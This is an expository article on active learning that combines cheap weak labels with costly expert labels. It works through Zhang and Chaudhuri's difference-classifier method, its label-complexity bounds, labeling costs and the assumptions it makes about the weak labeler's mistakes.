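# Combining Cheap Weak Labels with Costly Expert Labels

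## What are strong and weak labelers, and what is the learner trying to do?

Supervised machine learning starts from labeled examples, such as X-ray images with a diagnosis attached or online comments marked as hostile or harmless. The labels are often the expensive part. Building ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labeled images, took 48,940 crowd workers in 167 countries more than two years (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*). One way to spend less is to buy most labels from a cheap source that is sometimes wrong and only a few from a costly source that is right. Researchers call the cheap source a weak labeler and the costly one a strong labeler, or the expert.

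The standard example comes from *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015). A hospital wants a classifier for medical images. A physician can label them accurately, but the physician's time is expensive. A medical resident can label the same images for much less but will get some of them wrong. The learner, meaning the algorithm that produces the classifier, can get a label for any image from either of them. It tries to produce a classifier that agrees with the physician as often as possible, while using as few of the physician's labels as possible. Content review poses the same kind of problem, as does scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI behavior well when good judgment is too expensive or too hard to provide for every case.

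"Strong" here describes the physician's role, which is to provide the labels that define what counts as correct. The physician may be wrong about the patient, but the patient's actual condition is not part of the problem.

### The formal problem

Zhang and Chaudhuri start with a supply of unlabeled examples x and two possible labels, −1 and +1. The learner can query the expert, O, or the weak labeler, W, about any x. Each answers according to its own probabilities, so the same image may draw different answers from the two. The learner must pick its classifier from a fixed set H, the hypothesis class. Write err(h) for the probability that classifier h differs from O's label on a fresh example. The learner should output an h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

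err(h) ≤ (lowest error of any classifier in H) + ε,

with as few queries to O as possible. W may differ from O on any kind of example, and O's labels need not match any classifier in H perfectly.

In a toy version, each image is a single number between 0 and 1, the darkness of a spot, and the images are spread evenly over that range. Each classifier in H has a threshold τ and calls an image diseased if its number is at least τ. Suppose the physician's labels follow the threshold 0.60 except on a scattered 4% of images, where the label depends on something else in the picture. The best classifier in H, usually written h*, is then the threshold 0.60, and its error, written ν, is 4%. A learner that settles on 0.65 disagrees with h* on the 5% of images between the two thresholds. If none of the physician's exceptions fall in that range, the learner's error is 9%, and its *excess error*, the amount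 above ν, is 5 percentage points. More data can remove the excess error, but removing the other 4% would require a richer class than H.

A method is *consistent* if its excess error goes to zero as the data grow. The main danger with weak labels is that the method will be inconsistent. For example, its excess error might fall to 2 points after a thousand labels and still be 2 points after a million.

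Richer classes need more labels. The usual measure of richness is the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single image either label, but no threshold can label an image at 0.3 diseased and one at 0.7 healthy, so d = 1. Intervals ("diseased between a and b") can label two images in all four ways, but with three images they cannot include the outer two and skip the middle one, so d = 2. A learner that sends random examples to the expert needs on the order of d/ε² labels in general, and about dν/ε² when the best classifier's error ν is small but still well above ε. Cutting the target excess error from 10% to 1% can therefore require a hundred times as many expert labels.

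### Passive and active learning

A passive learner takes labels for whatever examples come along, while an active learner chooses which examples to have labeled. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) uses the textbook example of why choosing helps, a threshold with no exceptions. The learner asks about an image at 0.5, and the answer rules out half the range. It then asks about the middle of what remains. Ten questions locate the threshold to within about a thousandth, while a passive learner needs on the order of a thousand labels for the same precision. For precision ε, the active learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels and the passive learner 1/ε. A method's *label complexity* is the number of expert labels it needs to reach a given excess error.

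Binary search becomes unreliable once the physician's labels have exceptions, because a single odd answer at 0.5 can discard the half that contains 0.60. Zhang and Chaudhuri build on a more cautious method, disagreement-based active learning. The learner keeps every classifier that the labels so far have not ruled out with high confidence. When a new image arrives and all the remaining classifiers give it the same label, the learner adopts that label without asking the physician. Otherwise the image lies in the *disagreement region*, and the learner asks the physician for a label. If the remaining classifiers are the thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65, they all label 0.30 healthy and 0.90 diseased. They differ only on the tenth of images in between, so the learner asks for about ten labels per hundred images.

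How much this saves depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the remaining classifiers get closer to h*. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, measures this. For the classifiers that differ from h* on at most a share r of examples, we divide the share of examples on which at least two of them disagree by r. θ is the largest such ratio for any r down to a chosen scale. Thresholds within r of 0.60 disagree on a stretch of width 2r, so θ = 2. θ can be much larger for interval classifiers. If the best one calls every image healthy, any interval of width 0.01 differs from it on only 1% of images. Together those intervals cover the whole range, so the disagreement region includes every image and the ratio is 100.

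Disagreement-based learning needs about dθ(1 + ν²/ε²) labels, and passive learning needs about dν/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 1, θ = 2, ν = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 34 and 400. Because the constants are missing, the numbers only give a sense of scale.

The theory has since become more favorable to active learning. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the leading term of the best achievable label complexity is always smaller for active learning than for passive learning, and that it contains no disagreement coefficient. The experimental evidence is much weaker. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* that active learning alone improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling, while data augmentation and semi-supervised learning,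 which make more use of existing labels and unlabeled data, gave improvements of up to 60%. Active learning still helped when combined with those methods. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of choosing examples to train classifiers that detect anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, and none reliably beat random choice. A method that adds weak labels to active learning therefore has to beat both active learning alone and random sampling, and random sampling may be the harder baseline.

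### Random corruption and systematic error

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a weak labeler is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the physician in the threshold example always uses 0.60. Resident A knows this rule but mislabels each image at random with probability 10%. Resident B consistently applies the wrong threshold, 0.70, and so calls every image between 0.60 and 0.70 healthy. Both residents are 90% accurate, but A's mistakes are *random corruption* and B's are *systematic error*.

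If the learner trains on one resident's labels alone, it chooses the threshold that fits them best. *Learning from Data of Variable Quality* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2005) gives the formula that applies to resident A. If a labeler flips labels at rate η, a classifier with true error e will appear to have error e + η(1 − 2e). As long as η is below one half, a classifier with lower true error also has lower apparent error.

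| Threshold | True error | Apparent error on A's labels | Apparent error on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 18% | 0% |

With A's labels, the right threshold, 0.60, still fits best unless the sample is small and unlucky. Among 100 images, about five lie between 0.60 and 0.65, and A would have to mislabel at least three of them for 0.65 to look better, which happens less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 images, A would have to mislabel about half of fifty, which almost never happens. More of B's labels only make the learner more likely to choose 0.70, and the excess error stays at 10 points. If A's errors are independent, labeling each image three times and taking the majority cuts A's error rate from 10% to 2.8%. This doesn't help with B, who gives the same wrong answer each time.

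Crammer and colleagues also showed that a large amount of biased data can be of little use. In a simulation, they estimated a fair coin's chance of heads from eight sets of flips, where the larger sets came from more biased coins. The best estimate used only the four smallest sets, which held 660 of the 17,160 flips. Their error bound has one term for sampling noise, which shrinks as flips are added, and another for the average bias of the sets used, which more flips alone don't reduce.

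One advantage of B's mistakes is that they all fall in one region, so a learner that knew B goes wrong between 0.60 and 0.70 could send that tenth of the images to the physician and trust B on the rest. A's mistakes can't be predicted from the image. Real residents probably resemble B more than A. In a workshop version of their paper, Zhang and Chaudhuri argue that residents get easy or common cases right and err on rare cases or certain types of case. Their method suits that kind of labeler, but they acknowledge that it performs suboptimally when the weak labels are random corruptions of the expert's.

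### What labels cost

Theorists mostly treat weak labels as free. Zhang and Chaudhuri count only queries to the expert, O, and Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, explicitly set the cost of an expert label to 1 and a weak label to 0. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Chaudhuri's *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* asked whether the number of weak queries really does not matter, for instance with a large crowd of weak labelers. Younesian, Epema and Chen (2020), in *Active Learning for Noisy Data Streams Using Weak and Strong Labelers*, instead price an expert query at c times a weak one and give the learner a fixed budget for both. Their weak labeler only answers yes or no to a proposed label, so a single image can require several weak queries.

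Current prices suggest that either convention can be right. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $0.001 per label for labels from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and $0.083 per label for those from crowd workers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports costs per example of £0.41 for labels from three crowd workers, at most about $0.0025 for a model on the researchers' own hardware, and about $0.36 for the larger GPT-5.2 Pro. Crowd labels can also cost more than their list price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whom the word "they" refers to, 100 crowd-labeled examples cost $40.98. Discarding the work of unreliable workers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, more than the $68.75 the researchers paid for carefully recruited local students.

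Experts charge by the hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys who teach and grade AI models. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally from December 2026, puts advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance at $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform. If a judgement takes a $400-an-hour attorney six minutes, it costs $40, the price of some 40,000 labels from GPT-5.2, so treating the weak labels as free does no harm. If it takes a $24-an-hour specialist one minute, it costs $0.40, hardly more than a label from GPT-5.2 Pro, so the learner might as well ask the specialist every time.

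The same kind of worker can also be a weak labeler in one project and a strong one in another. Hakimi and colleagues used crowd workers as their expensive source and treated the crowd's majority vote as correct. When a domain expert relabeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, the expert and the crowd agreed on 88.3%. A classifier that always matched the crowd would therefore still disagree with that expert on about one comment in nine.

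### Where the problem came from

Crammer and colleagues assumed that the learner knows at least an upper bound on how bad each pile of data is. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012) dropped that assumption in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*. Their learner faces several teachers with different and unknown areas of expertise, each charging one unit per answer. In their example, a search company checks whether the Los Angeles Kings' site is a good result for a query about New York's hockey team. A hockey fan knows it is not, but other teachers may only think they know. The learner must work out whom to ask from the answers alone.

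Researchers began to study the split between one cheap source and one expert source at about the same time. *Learning from Weak Teachers* (Urner, Ben-David and Shamir, 2012) modeled a weak teacher who is reliable where similar examples share a label and less reliable near the boundary between classes. In 2014, Malago, Cesa-Bianchi and Renders studied strong and weak annotators in the online setting, where examples arrive one at a time, but only for linear classifiers and robust regression. A NeurIPS reviewer found Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm extremely close to that work and thought the novelty was that its guarantees covered nearly any hypothesis class.

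Another of the reviewers preferred to think of the weak labeler as an existing classifier, perhaps left over from an older system, that can label everything at almost no cost. In 2022, Chen and colleagues described content-review systems that work this way, with a pre-trained model supplying a possibly wrong label in place of a human reviewer. Today the classifier is usually a language model. GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974 comments in Hakimi and colleagues' pool for $28, and classifiers trained on its labels beat those trained on 3,800 crowd labels that had cost $316. But language models also make systematic errors. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and GPT-5.2 with a simpler prompt both flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. A learner might be able to predict such mistakes from a comment's topic, using a difference classifier, which predicts where the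 weak labeler and the expert disagree.

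## Can a learner predict where the weak labeler is wrong?

If a resident's mistakes follow a pattern, the learner can try to learn it. One way is to ask both the resident and the physician about a modest number of images and use their answers to train a difference classifier, which predicts where the two will disagree. The learner then runs ordinary active learning, asking the physician where the classifier predicts a disagreement and the resident everywhere else. Zhang and Chaudhuri showed in 2015 that this plan is statistically inconsistent. Their method keeps the plan but trains the difference classifier differently.

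### Why the obvious plan fails

In the threshold example, suppose the physician calls an image diseased exactly when its number is at least 0.60. Resident C wrongly calls images between 0.60 and 0.64 healthy because they are borderline, and images between 0.80 and 0.90 healthy because they show a type of lesion C has not learned to recognize. Suppose also that the difference classifier has to be a single interval ("they disagree between a and b").

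No single interval matches both stretches. The interval from 0.60 to 0.90 covers all of C's mistakes, but it also covers the stretch from 0.64 to 0.80, where C is right, so it is wrong on 16% of images. The interval from 0.80 to 0.90 is wrong only on the borderline images, which are 4% of the total, so ordinary training selects that one. The learner then sends images between 0.80 and 0.90 to the physician and uses C's labels for the rest. The resulting training labels are all healthy below 0.64 and diseased above, so a threshold of 0.64 fits them perfectly and gives the learner an excess error of 4 points. Training on more images would not reduce this error, because their labels would also fit 0.64.

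The difference classifier's missed disagreements do much more harm than its false alarms. A false alarm wastes one expert label, but a missed disagreement puts a wrong label into the training set, and these wrong labels never average out because C gives the same wrong answer every time. A richer class of difference classifiers, such as pairs of intervals, would solve this case. But the number of stretches the resident gets wrong is unknown in advance, and richer classes need more expert labels to train.

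### Two repairs

Zhang and Chaudhuri's first repair is *cost-sensitive* training. The learner caps missed disagreements, then picks the difference classifier that flags the fewest images while staying within the cap. If the cap is 1% of images, the shortest interval that meets it is 0.29 long, for instance from 0.61 to 0.90. The physician now gets 29 questions per hundred images, 16 of them unnecessary, and the learned threshold is off by at most 0.01. The bias goes to zero if the learner lowers the cap as its target excess error decreases.

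A flag means only that C may be wrong, so the learner can't safely skip the physician and reverse C's answer on every flagged image, even though there are only two labels. Reversing C's answers between 0.64 and 0.80 would create 16 wrong labels per hundred images. A learner that also capped false alarms could reverse answers safely. Zhang and Chaudhuri miss this option when they write that no algorithm can be consistent and also save labels if the weak labeler always contradicts the expert. A learner that checked a sample of images with both labelers would detect the pattern and could reverse every later weak label.

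To reach an excess error of ε, the learner needs a cap of about ε. Training under that cap takes about d′/ε expert labels, where d′ is the VC dimension of the difference class. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers suspected that the difference classifier would need nearly as many labels as the target classifier. Zhang and Chaudhuri replied that it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while standard supervised learning needs 1/ε². It needs fewer because confirming that an error almost never happens is easier than comparing two substantial error rates. If a difference classifier misses nothing in 300 images, its miss rate is probably below 1%, but distinguishing a 10% error rate from an 11% one takes several thousand images.

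Even d′/ε can be too many expert labels, and the second repair reduces that number. An active learner only asks about images in its current disagreement region, where classifiers disagree with each other, not where the resident disagrees with the physician. The difference classifier therefore only has to work inside that region. If the region holds a share φ of all images, a miss rate of ε/φ inside it amounts to φ × ε/φ = ε of all images. This looser requirement reduces the number of expert labels to about d′φ/ε. For intervals, with d′ = 2, ε = 0.01 and φ = 0.10, that is 20 labels instead of the 200 needed to train on all images, ignoring constants and logarithms.

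The permitted miss rate ε/φ grows as φ shrinks, and a reviewer worried that it "will blow up." But the rate applies to a shrinking region, so the total number of wrong labels stays bounded. Once the region is much smaller than ε, any difference classifier is accurate enough.

Restricting the region can also make the resident's mistakes easier to describe. Once the remaining thresholds all lie between 0.55 and 0.65, they all classify images between 0.80 and 0.90 as diseased, so the learner never requests labels for the lesions that C doesn't recognize. C's only mistakes that still matter form a single interval, from 0.60 to 0.64, which the difference class can match exactly.

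### One epoch of the algorithm

The physician first labels every image in a batch, and the algorithm then works in rounds called epochs. The target excess error in epoch k is ε_k = 2^−k, so it halves each epoch and falls below 0.001 by the tenth.

The learner begins the epoch by finding the disagreement region, which it can do without listing the remaining classifiers. To test an image, it trains the best classifier it can on the labels from the previous epoch, then trains a second that must give the image the opposite label from the first. If the second classifier's training error is higher by more than 1.5ε_k, here 4.7 points, all the remaining classifiers agree on the image. For example, a threshold that labels an image at 0.90 healthy would have to be above 0.90 and would get 30% of images wrong, so the learner treats the image as diseased. Labeling an image at 0.62 healthy raises the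 error by only 2 points, so that image is in the disagreement region, which runs from about 0.55 to 0.65.

Next, the learner samples images from the region and asks both the resident and the physician to label each one. It trains a new difference classifier on these labels, subject to the cap on missed disagreements. With Resident C, the difference classifier flags roughly the stretch from 0.60 to 0.64. The learner repeats this training in every epoch because the region keeps changing.

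The learner then builds a new training set from fresh images. Each image gets its label from one of three sources:

- If the image lies outside the disagreement region, the learner infers the label.
- If it lies inside the region and the difference classifier flags it, the physician labels it.
- If it lies inside the region and the difference classifier does not flag it, the resident labels it.

Out of 1,000 images, the learner infers about 900 labels, the physician supplies 40 and the resident supplies 60. Ordinary disagreement-based learning would have sent all 100 images in the disagreement region to the physician. The number of images needed depends on the error of the best classifier, ν, which is unknown. So the learner tries batches of 2, 4, 8 and so on until the error bound it computes from the batch is small enough. The last batch becomes the training set, which the learner uses to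 find the disagreement region in the next epoch.

### What the method assumes

Write DIS(r) for the disagreement region of all classifiers that differ from the best classifier, h*, on at most a share r of images. Write h^df for a difference classifier, where h^df(x) = +1 predicts that the physician's label y_O and the resident's label y_W will differ. Zhang and Chaudhuri's Assumption 1 is that for every r and η above zero, the difference class contains an h^df with

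P(h^df(x) = −1, x ∈ DIS(r), y_O ≠ y_W) ≤ η

P(h^df(x) = +1, x ∈ DIS(r)) ≤ α(r, η).

Some difference classifier flags at most a share α of images and misses disagreements on at most a share η. α never exceeds the size of the disagreement region. If α is much smaller than that, the resident can answer many of the questions that would otherwise go to the physician.

The reviewers disagreed about how restrictive Assumption 1 is. One thought it "seems very strong", especially the limit α on how many images are flagged. Another thought it was not restrictive at all, because it always holds for large enough η and α. Formally, the second reviewer is right, as long as the class includes the trivial difference classifier that flags every image. That classifier misses none of the resident's errors, and α can be as large as the disagreement region. In that worst case, the learner sends every question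 to the physician and becomes an ordinary active learner.

Savings require much more, namely a small α. In their rebuttal, Zhang and Chaudhuri named two implicit assumptions behind a small α: the resident must rarely disagree with the physician, and a simple difference classifier must fit the disagreements. A resident who errs at random violates the second assumption. A doubly robust estimator doesn't need to predict the errors, because it corrects weak labels with a reweighted random sample of expert labels.

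Another reviewer said the most important issue for the paper to discuss was whether a good difference classifier exists, and asked what kinds of labelers would have one. Zhang and Chaudhuri pointed to one worked example, with linear separators, and ran no experiments, so they left open how often real weak labelers have a good difference classifier. When a reviewer asked for an upper limit on d′, they didn't give one. They replied that the user chooses the difference class and that its VC dimension may be much larger than that of the target class.

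The learner does not need α in advance. It can count the images that the difference classifier flags, and if nearly all are flagged, the resident's labels are of little use. But by then the learner has already paid for the expert labels that trained the difference classifier.

### The guarantees

Theorem 1 is the consistency result. If Assumption 1 holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final classifier ĥ satisfies

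err(ĥ) ≤ err(h*) + ε,

where err still counts disagreements with the physician.

This is not obvious, because most of the training labels are inferred or come from the resident, not the physician. Outside the disagreement region, the inferred labels are the ones h* would give. Where the physician's label differs, the inferred label makes h* look better than it is, which only makes the learner less likely to reject it. The resident's labels can mislead the learner, but cost-sensitive training keeps missed disagreements below ε_k/64 of all images. The proof shows that, even allowing for sampling error, these missed disagreements change the apparent gap between two classifiers' errors by at most ε_k/16, which is too little to keep the epoch from meeting its target.

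Theorem 2 limits the number of expert labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is at most

A · d(ν²/ε² + 1) + θ · d′(ν/ε + 1),

where A is the largest value of [α(2ν + r, r/1024) + r] / (2ν + r) for any r from ε up. Disagreement-based active learning with the physician alone needs about θ · d(ν²/ε² + 1).

The term with A counts the expert labels used to train the target classifier. The factor d(ν²/ε² + 1) is the same as in ordinary active learning, but A replaces the disagreement coefficient θ. A is the same kind of ratio as θ, but it counts only the part of the disagreement region that the difference classifier flags. If the difference classifier flags everything, A is of the same order as θ and the method has no advantage over ordinary active learning.

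The term with d′ is the number of expert labels needed to train the difference classifiers. It grows with ν/ε, while the main term grows with ν²/ε², so this overhead becomes a smaller part of the total as the target excess error falls. When the target error is higher, the overhead can cancel the savings in labels. In the earlier threshold example with d = 1, θ = 2, ν = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, the physician alone needed 34 labels by the formula. With interval difference classifiers (d′ = 2), the overhead is 20 labels, and the main term adds 17 even if A is only 1, for a total of 37. At ε = 0.001, the totals are about 3,200 for the physician alone and 1,770 with the resident's help.

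If some classifier in the target class matches the physician perfectly, so that ν = 0, the 1/ε² growth disappears, and the overhead is as large as the number of physician labels ordinary active learning needs whenever d′ is about equal to d. Zhang and Chaudhuri recommend a simpler difference class in this case. Hardly any class is simpler than thresholds, so if the physician always follows the 0.60 rule, it would be better to ignore Resident C and use ordinary active learning. The method is more useful when the physician's labels don't fit the target class well and ordinary active learning needs many of them.

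The theorem does not bound the number of questions to the resident. When a reviewer asked about this number, Zhang and Chaudhuri replied that it is of the same order as the total number of labels in ordinary disagreement-based learning, plus the overhead for the difference classifier. Cheap weak labels can therefore replace many expert labels, but the learner may need as many weak labels as it would have needed from the expert alone.

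Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider a compromise target, in which the label treated as correct comes from the physician with probability 1 − β and from the resident with probability β. The number of expert labels needed then falls further, to roughly 1 − β times its previous value. Part of this reduction comes from a lower standard, since some of the resident's mistakes now count as correct.

### Mistakes near the decision boundary

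The disagreement region shrinks toward the boundary between healthy and diseased, so the resident's accuracy far from the boundary soon stops mattering. In the workshop version of the paper, Zhang and Chaudhuri mention a weak labeler who consistently mislabels a whole cluster of examples. If the cluster lies well away from the boundary, as C's unrecognized lesions do, the learner soon infers those labels for itself.

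C's borderline mistakes do matter, but they are all above 0.60. However narrow the region becomes, C is right about the half below 0.60, so the resident can keep answering about half of the questions. This fits Zhang and Chaudhuri's general condition for lasting savings, which is that the weak labeler agrees with the expert on a constant fraction of the examples close to the boundary.

Resident D gets every image between 0.58 and 0.62 wrong and every other image right. D's overall accuracy is 96%, compared with 86% for C. In the third epoch, the disagreement region is about 0.375 wide, and the difference classifier flags only 11% of it. In the fifth epoch, it flags 43%. From the seventh epoch on, the whole region lies between 0.58 and 0.62, so the learner sends every question to the physician. It also keeps paying to train difference classifiers that flag everything. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest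 switching to plain active learning at that point if one suspects this kind of weak labeler.

These early savings are worth little when the target is strict. For epoch k, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the expert labels that go into the target classifier is

d(2ν + ε_{k−1})(α + ε_{k−1}) / ε_k².

When ν is well above ε_k and α has stopped changing, halving the target roughly quadruples this number. Suppose the physician departs from the threshold on 4% of images and the learner runs ten epochs with the physician alone. The last epoch then uses nearly three quarters of all expert labels, according to the formula, and the first six together use about 1%. A resident like D could help a learner that stops after six epochs, when excess error is about 1.6 points, but would save almost no expert labels for one that continues until excess error is 0.1 points.

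This pattern of mistakes is probably common, since borderline cases tend to be harder for people with less training. Urner, Ben-David and Shamir modeled a weak teacher with a similar pattern in 2012. For a strict target, D saves fewer expert labels than C, even though D is more accurate.

### A worked case with linear separators

In Zhang and Chaudhuri's one detailed example, the data points are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. Each classifier labels everything on one side of a flat boundary through the center as positive. A difference classifier combines two of these classifiers and predicts a disagreement wherever their labels differ, which is in a pair of opposite wedges. The VC dimension of this difference class is at most 5d.

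The disagreement coefficient can be as large as √d here. In high dimensions most of the ball's volume lies close to any given boundary through the center, so boundaries that are only slightly tilted against each other can still disagree, taken together, on a large share of the examples. Suppose some difference classifier misses nothing and flags at most a share g of all examples. With the weak labeler's help, the number of expert labels is then at most about

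d · max(g/ν, 1) · (ν²/ε² + 1) + d^{3/2}(ν/ε + 1),

while disagreement-based learning with the expert alone needs about d^{3/2}(ν²/ε² + 1).

Let d = 100, ν = 0.05, g = 0.05 and ε = 0.001. The expert-only formula gives 1,000 × 2,501, or about 2.5 million, expert labels. With the weak labeler, the target classifier takes about 250,000 expert labels and the difference classifiers about 51,000, for a total of about 0.3 million, roughly an eighth as many. The table shows how this saving depends on the target and on the share of examples flagged.

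| Target excess error ε | Flagged share g | Expert alone | With weak labeler | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 2,200 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 26,000 | 8,600 | 3.0-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 2.50 million | 0.30 million | 8.3-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.50 million | 0.55 million | 4.5-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 2.50 million | 1.30 million | 1.9-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.50 million | 2.55 million | none |

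These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show the ratio between two bounds rather than real label counts. The constants in the proof are so large that, even for one-dimensional thresholds, the opening batch that the physician labels in full would contain more than a billion images. Constants can also change the ratio. The difference class can have a VC dimension of 5d, and including that factor of five raises the overhead to 255,000 labels and reduces the saving from eightfold to fivefold.

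In the table, adding a weak labeler to active learning helps only when the target is strict and the flagged region is small. If either condition fails, the learner does slightly worse than with the expert alone. These results don't support one reviewer's conclusion that adding a weak labeler can nearly always be beneficial.

### Better use of the expert alone

The eightfold saving also depends on the comparison with disagreement-based learning, which uses more expert labels than necessary. A year earlier, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, gave a method that uses only expert labels and needs fewer of them. Its predictor either labels an image or abstains, and the expert labels only images on which the predictor abstains, rather than every image in the disagreement region. The predictor may label an image on which the remaining classifiers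 disagree, as long as each of them differs from the predictor's labels on no more than a small share of images.

For linear separators, this removes the factor √d. With the same numbers as before, and still ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2014 method needs about dν²/ε² = 250,000 expert labels and no weak labels. The 2015 method needs slightly more expert labels, 300,000, even with a weak labeler. The leading term of Hanneke's bound does not contain θ for any hypothesis class, so replacing θ with the smaller number A is no longer enough to show that a weak labeler beats the best use of the expert alone.

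The 2015 method could still need fewer expert labels than the 2014 method if g is well below ν. Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound on the total doesn't show this, because its factor max(g/ν, 1) stays at 1 once g falls below ν. In the bound for a single epoch, however, the number of expert labels keeps falling as the difference classifier flags fewer examples. If g is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, adding up the epochs gives roughly dνg/ε², or 50,000 labels. The overhead brings the total to about 100,000, compared with 250,000 for the 2014 method. This requires the weak labeler to disagree with the expert on at most 1% of examples when the best classifier in the class disagrees on 5%. A good resident might manage that if the hospital's classifier is crude.

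## What must be assumed about the weak labeler's mistakes?

The savings in Zhang and Chaudhuri's method depend on a difference classifier that covers nearly all of the resident's mistakes without flagging too many images. Chen and colleagues call this requirement *realizability* of the difference classifier and consider it too strong for many real systems. A class is realizable for a task if it contains a function that does the task. The term can be confusing here because the learner searches two classes, one for the target classifier and one for the difference classifier.

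The target class H does not have to be realizable, because the guarantee only compares the learner with the best classifier in H. The difference class doesn't have to match the resident's mistakes exactly either.

As long as the class of classifiers includes the trivial one that flags every image, a wrong assumption about the resident's mistakes means the learner needs more expert labels, but it doesn't make the learner less accurate. Most of the rival assumptions below are riskier, because a learner that relies on a false one can choose the wrong classifier without any warning.

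### Random mistakes

Suppose the resident gives the wrong answer with probability p on every image, whatever the image shows. Let u be the share of all images that are in the disagreement region and that the difference classifier does not flag. The resident labels these images and gets a share p of them wrong. If missed disagreements may total at most η, then

p · u ≤ η, and so u ≤ η/p.

Resident A has p = 0.1. With η = 0.001, A can label at most 0.01 of all images. If the disagreement region contains 0.30 of all images, the physician has to label the remaining 0.29, or about 97% of the questions, even though A is right 90% of the time. A richer difference class would not help, because nothing in the image indicates when A will make a mistake.

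The algorithm's settings give a similar result. In the threshold example, the disagreement region in epoch k is about 3ε_k wide and the cap on missed disagreements is ε_k/64. Both halve each epoch, so A gets at most about 5% of the questions in every epoch.

A resident with the same accuracy can be far more useful if the mistakes are concentrated. Suppose a resident is always right on one half of the region and errs at random on 20% of the other half. Under the same cap, this resident can label the whole reliable half, or 0.15 of all images, plus 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 from the other half, which together make up 52% of the questions. If the resident also errs on 1% of the reliable half, the most they can label is 0.001/0.01 = 0.10 of all images, or a third of the questions. Cutting the cap to 0.0001 for the same region would reduce this to about 3% of the questions. The method therefore needs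 a large, recognizable set of images on which the resident is almost never wrong.

### Rich difference classes

A learner that doesn't know what the resident's mistakes look like might choose a very flexible difference class, to be fairly sure that it contains a useful classifier. But a more flexible class takes more expert labels to learn. Chen and colleagues point out that the labels needed to train the difference classifier dominate the total once the class's VC dimension, d′, reaches about 1/ε.

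The bounds from the previous section show why. When ν is well above ε, training the difference classifiers takes about θd′ν/ε expert labels, and ordinary active learning takes about θdν²/ε² in total. Training alone therefore takes more labels than ordinary active learning if d′ is above dν/ε, which grows like 1/ε when d and ν are fixed. For thresholds with ν = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, the two counts are equal at d′ = 4. This is the VC dimension of pairs of intervals, which could match Resident C's mistakes exactly.

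Neural networks are far beyond that point. Their VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. By this formula, even a small network with 10,000 weights would therefore need on the order of 100,000 expert labels, compared with 34 for the physician alone.

That comparison is a little unfair, since few people would pair a neural difference classifier with a one-number threshold. If the target classifier is a network of the same size, d′ equals d and the overhead is only about 30% of what ordinary active learning needs, but both totals are then far more labels than a hospital could afford. VC dimension is a worst-case measure, and networks often learn from many fewer examples than it suggests. A neural difference classifier might therefore still work well, although the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

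Chen and colleagues call disagreement-based learning impractical at the scale of networks because the model would need retraining too often. A flexible network can also usually fit either label to a new image with almost no increase in training error, so nearly every image would fall in the disagreement region.

Chen and colleagues' method doesn't need a difference class, but it assumes that the weak labeler's error rate varies little within the disagreement region. They concede that Zhang and Chaudhuri's approach can do better when a difference class simpler than H contains a good classifier.

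### Rival assumptions

| Assumption | What it permits | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A good difference classifier exists | Using the weak labeler wherever it is almost never wrong | Mistakes that strike at random |
| Every example has the same chance of a wrong label | Learning from weak labels alone | Random mistakes concentrated on one kind of example |
| Mistakes are concentrated where similar examples have different labels | Trusting weak labels wherever similar examples share a label | A whole group of similar examples with the same wrong label |
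| A noticeable share of a crowd is perfect | A number of expert labels that does not grow as the target gets stricter | A small mistake that the whole crowd shares |
| Labelers err independently, given the true label | Estimating each labeler's accuracy without an expert | Two labelers with the same blind spot |

**Uniform random noise.** If the labeler errs at the same rate p everywhere, enough weak labels will identify the best classifier, as with Resident A. The learner needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many weak labels as expert labels, which is 1.6 times as many at p = 0.1 and 25 times as many at p = 0.4.

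Random mistakes can mislead the learner if their rate varies across images. Suppose the physician calls an image diseased at 0.60 and above and also between 0.30 and 0.40. The best threshold is 0.60, with an error of 10%, while 0.30 has an error of 20%. Now suppose a resident errs at random on 45% of images between 0.40 and 0.60 and on none elsewhere. This resident is 91% accurate overall and more likely right than wrong on every image. But measured against the resident's labels, the error is 19% for the threshold 0.60 and 11% for 0.30. The learner therefore picks 0.30, and its excess error stays at 10 points however many labels it collects. This could not happen if H contained the physician's exact rule.

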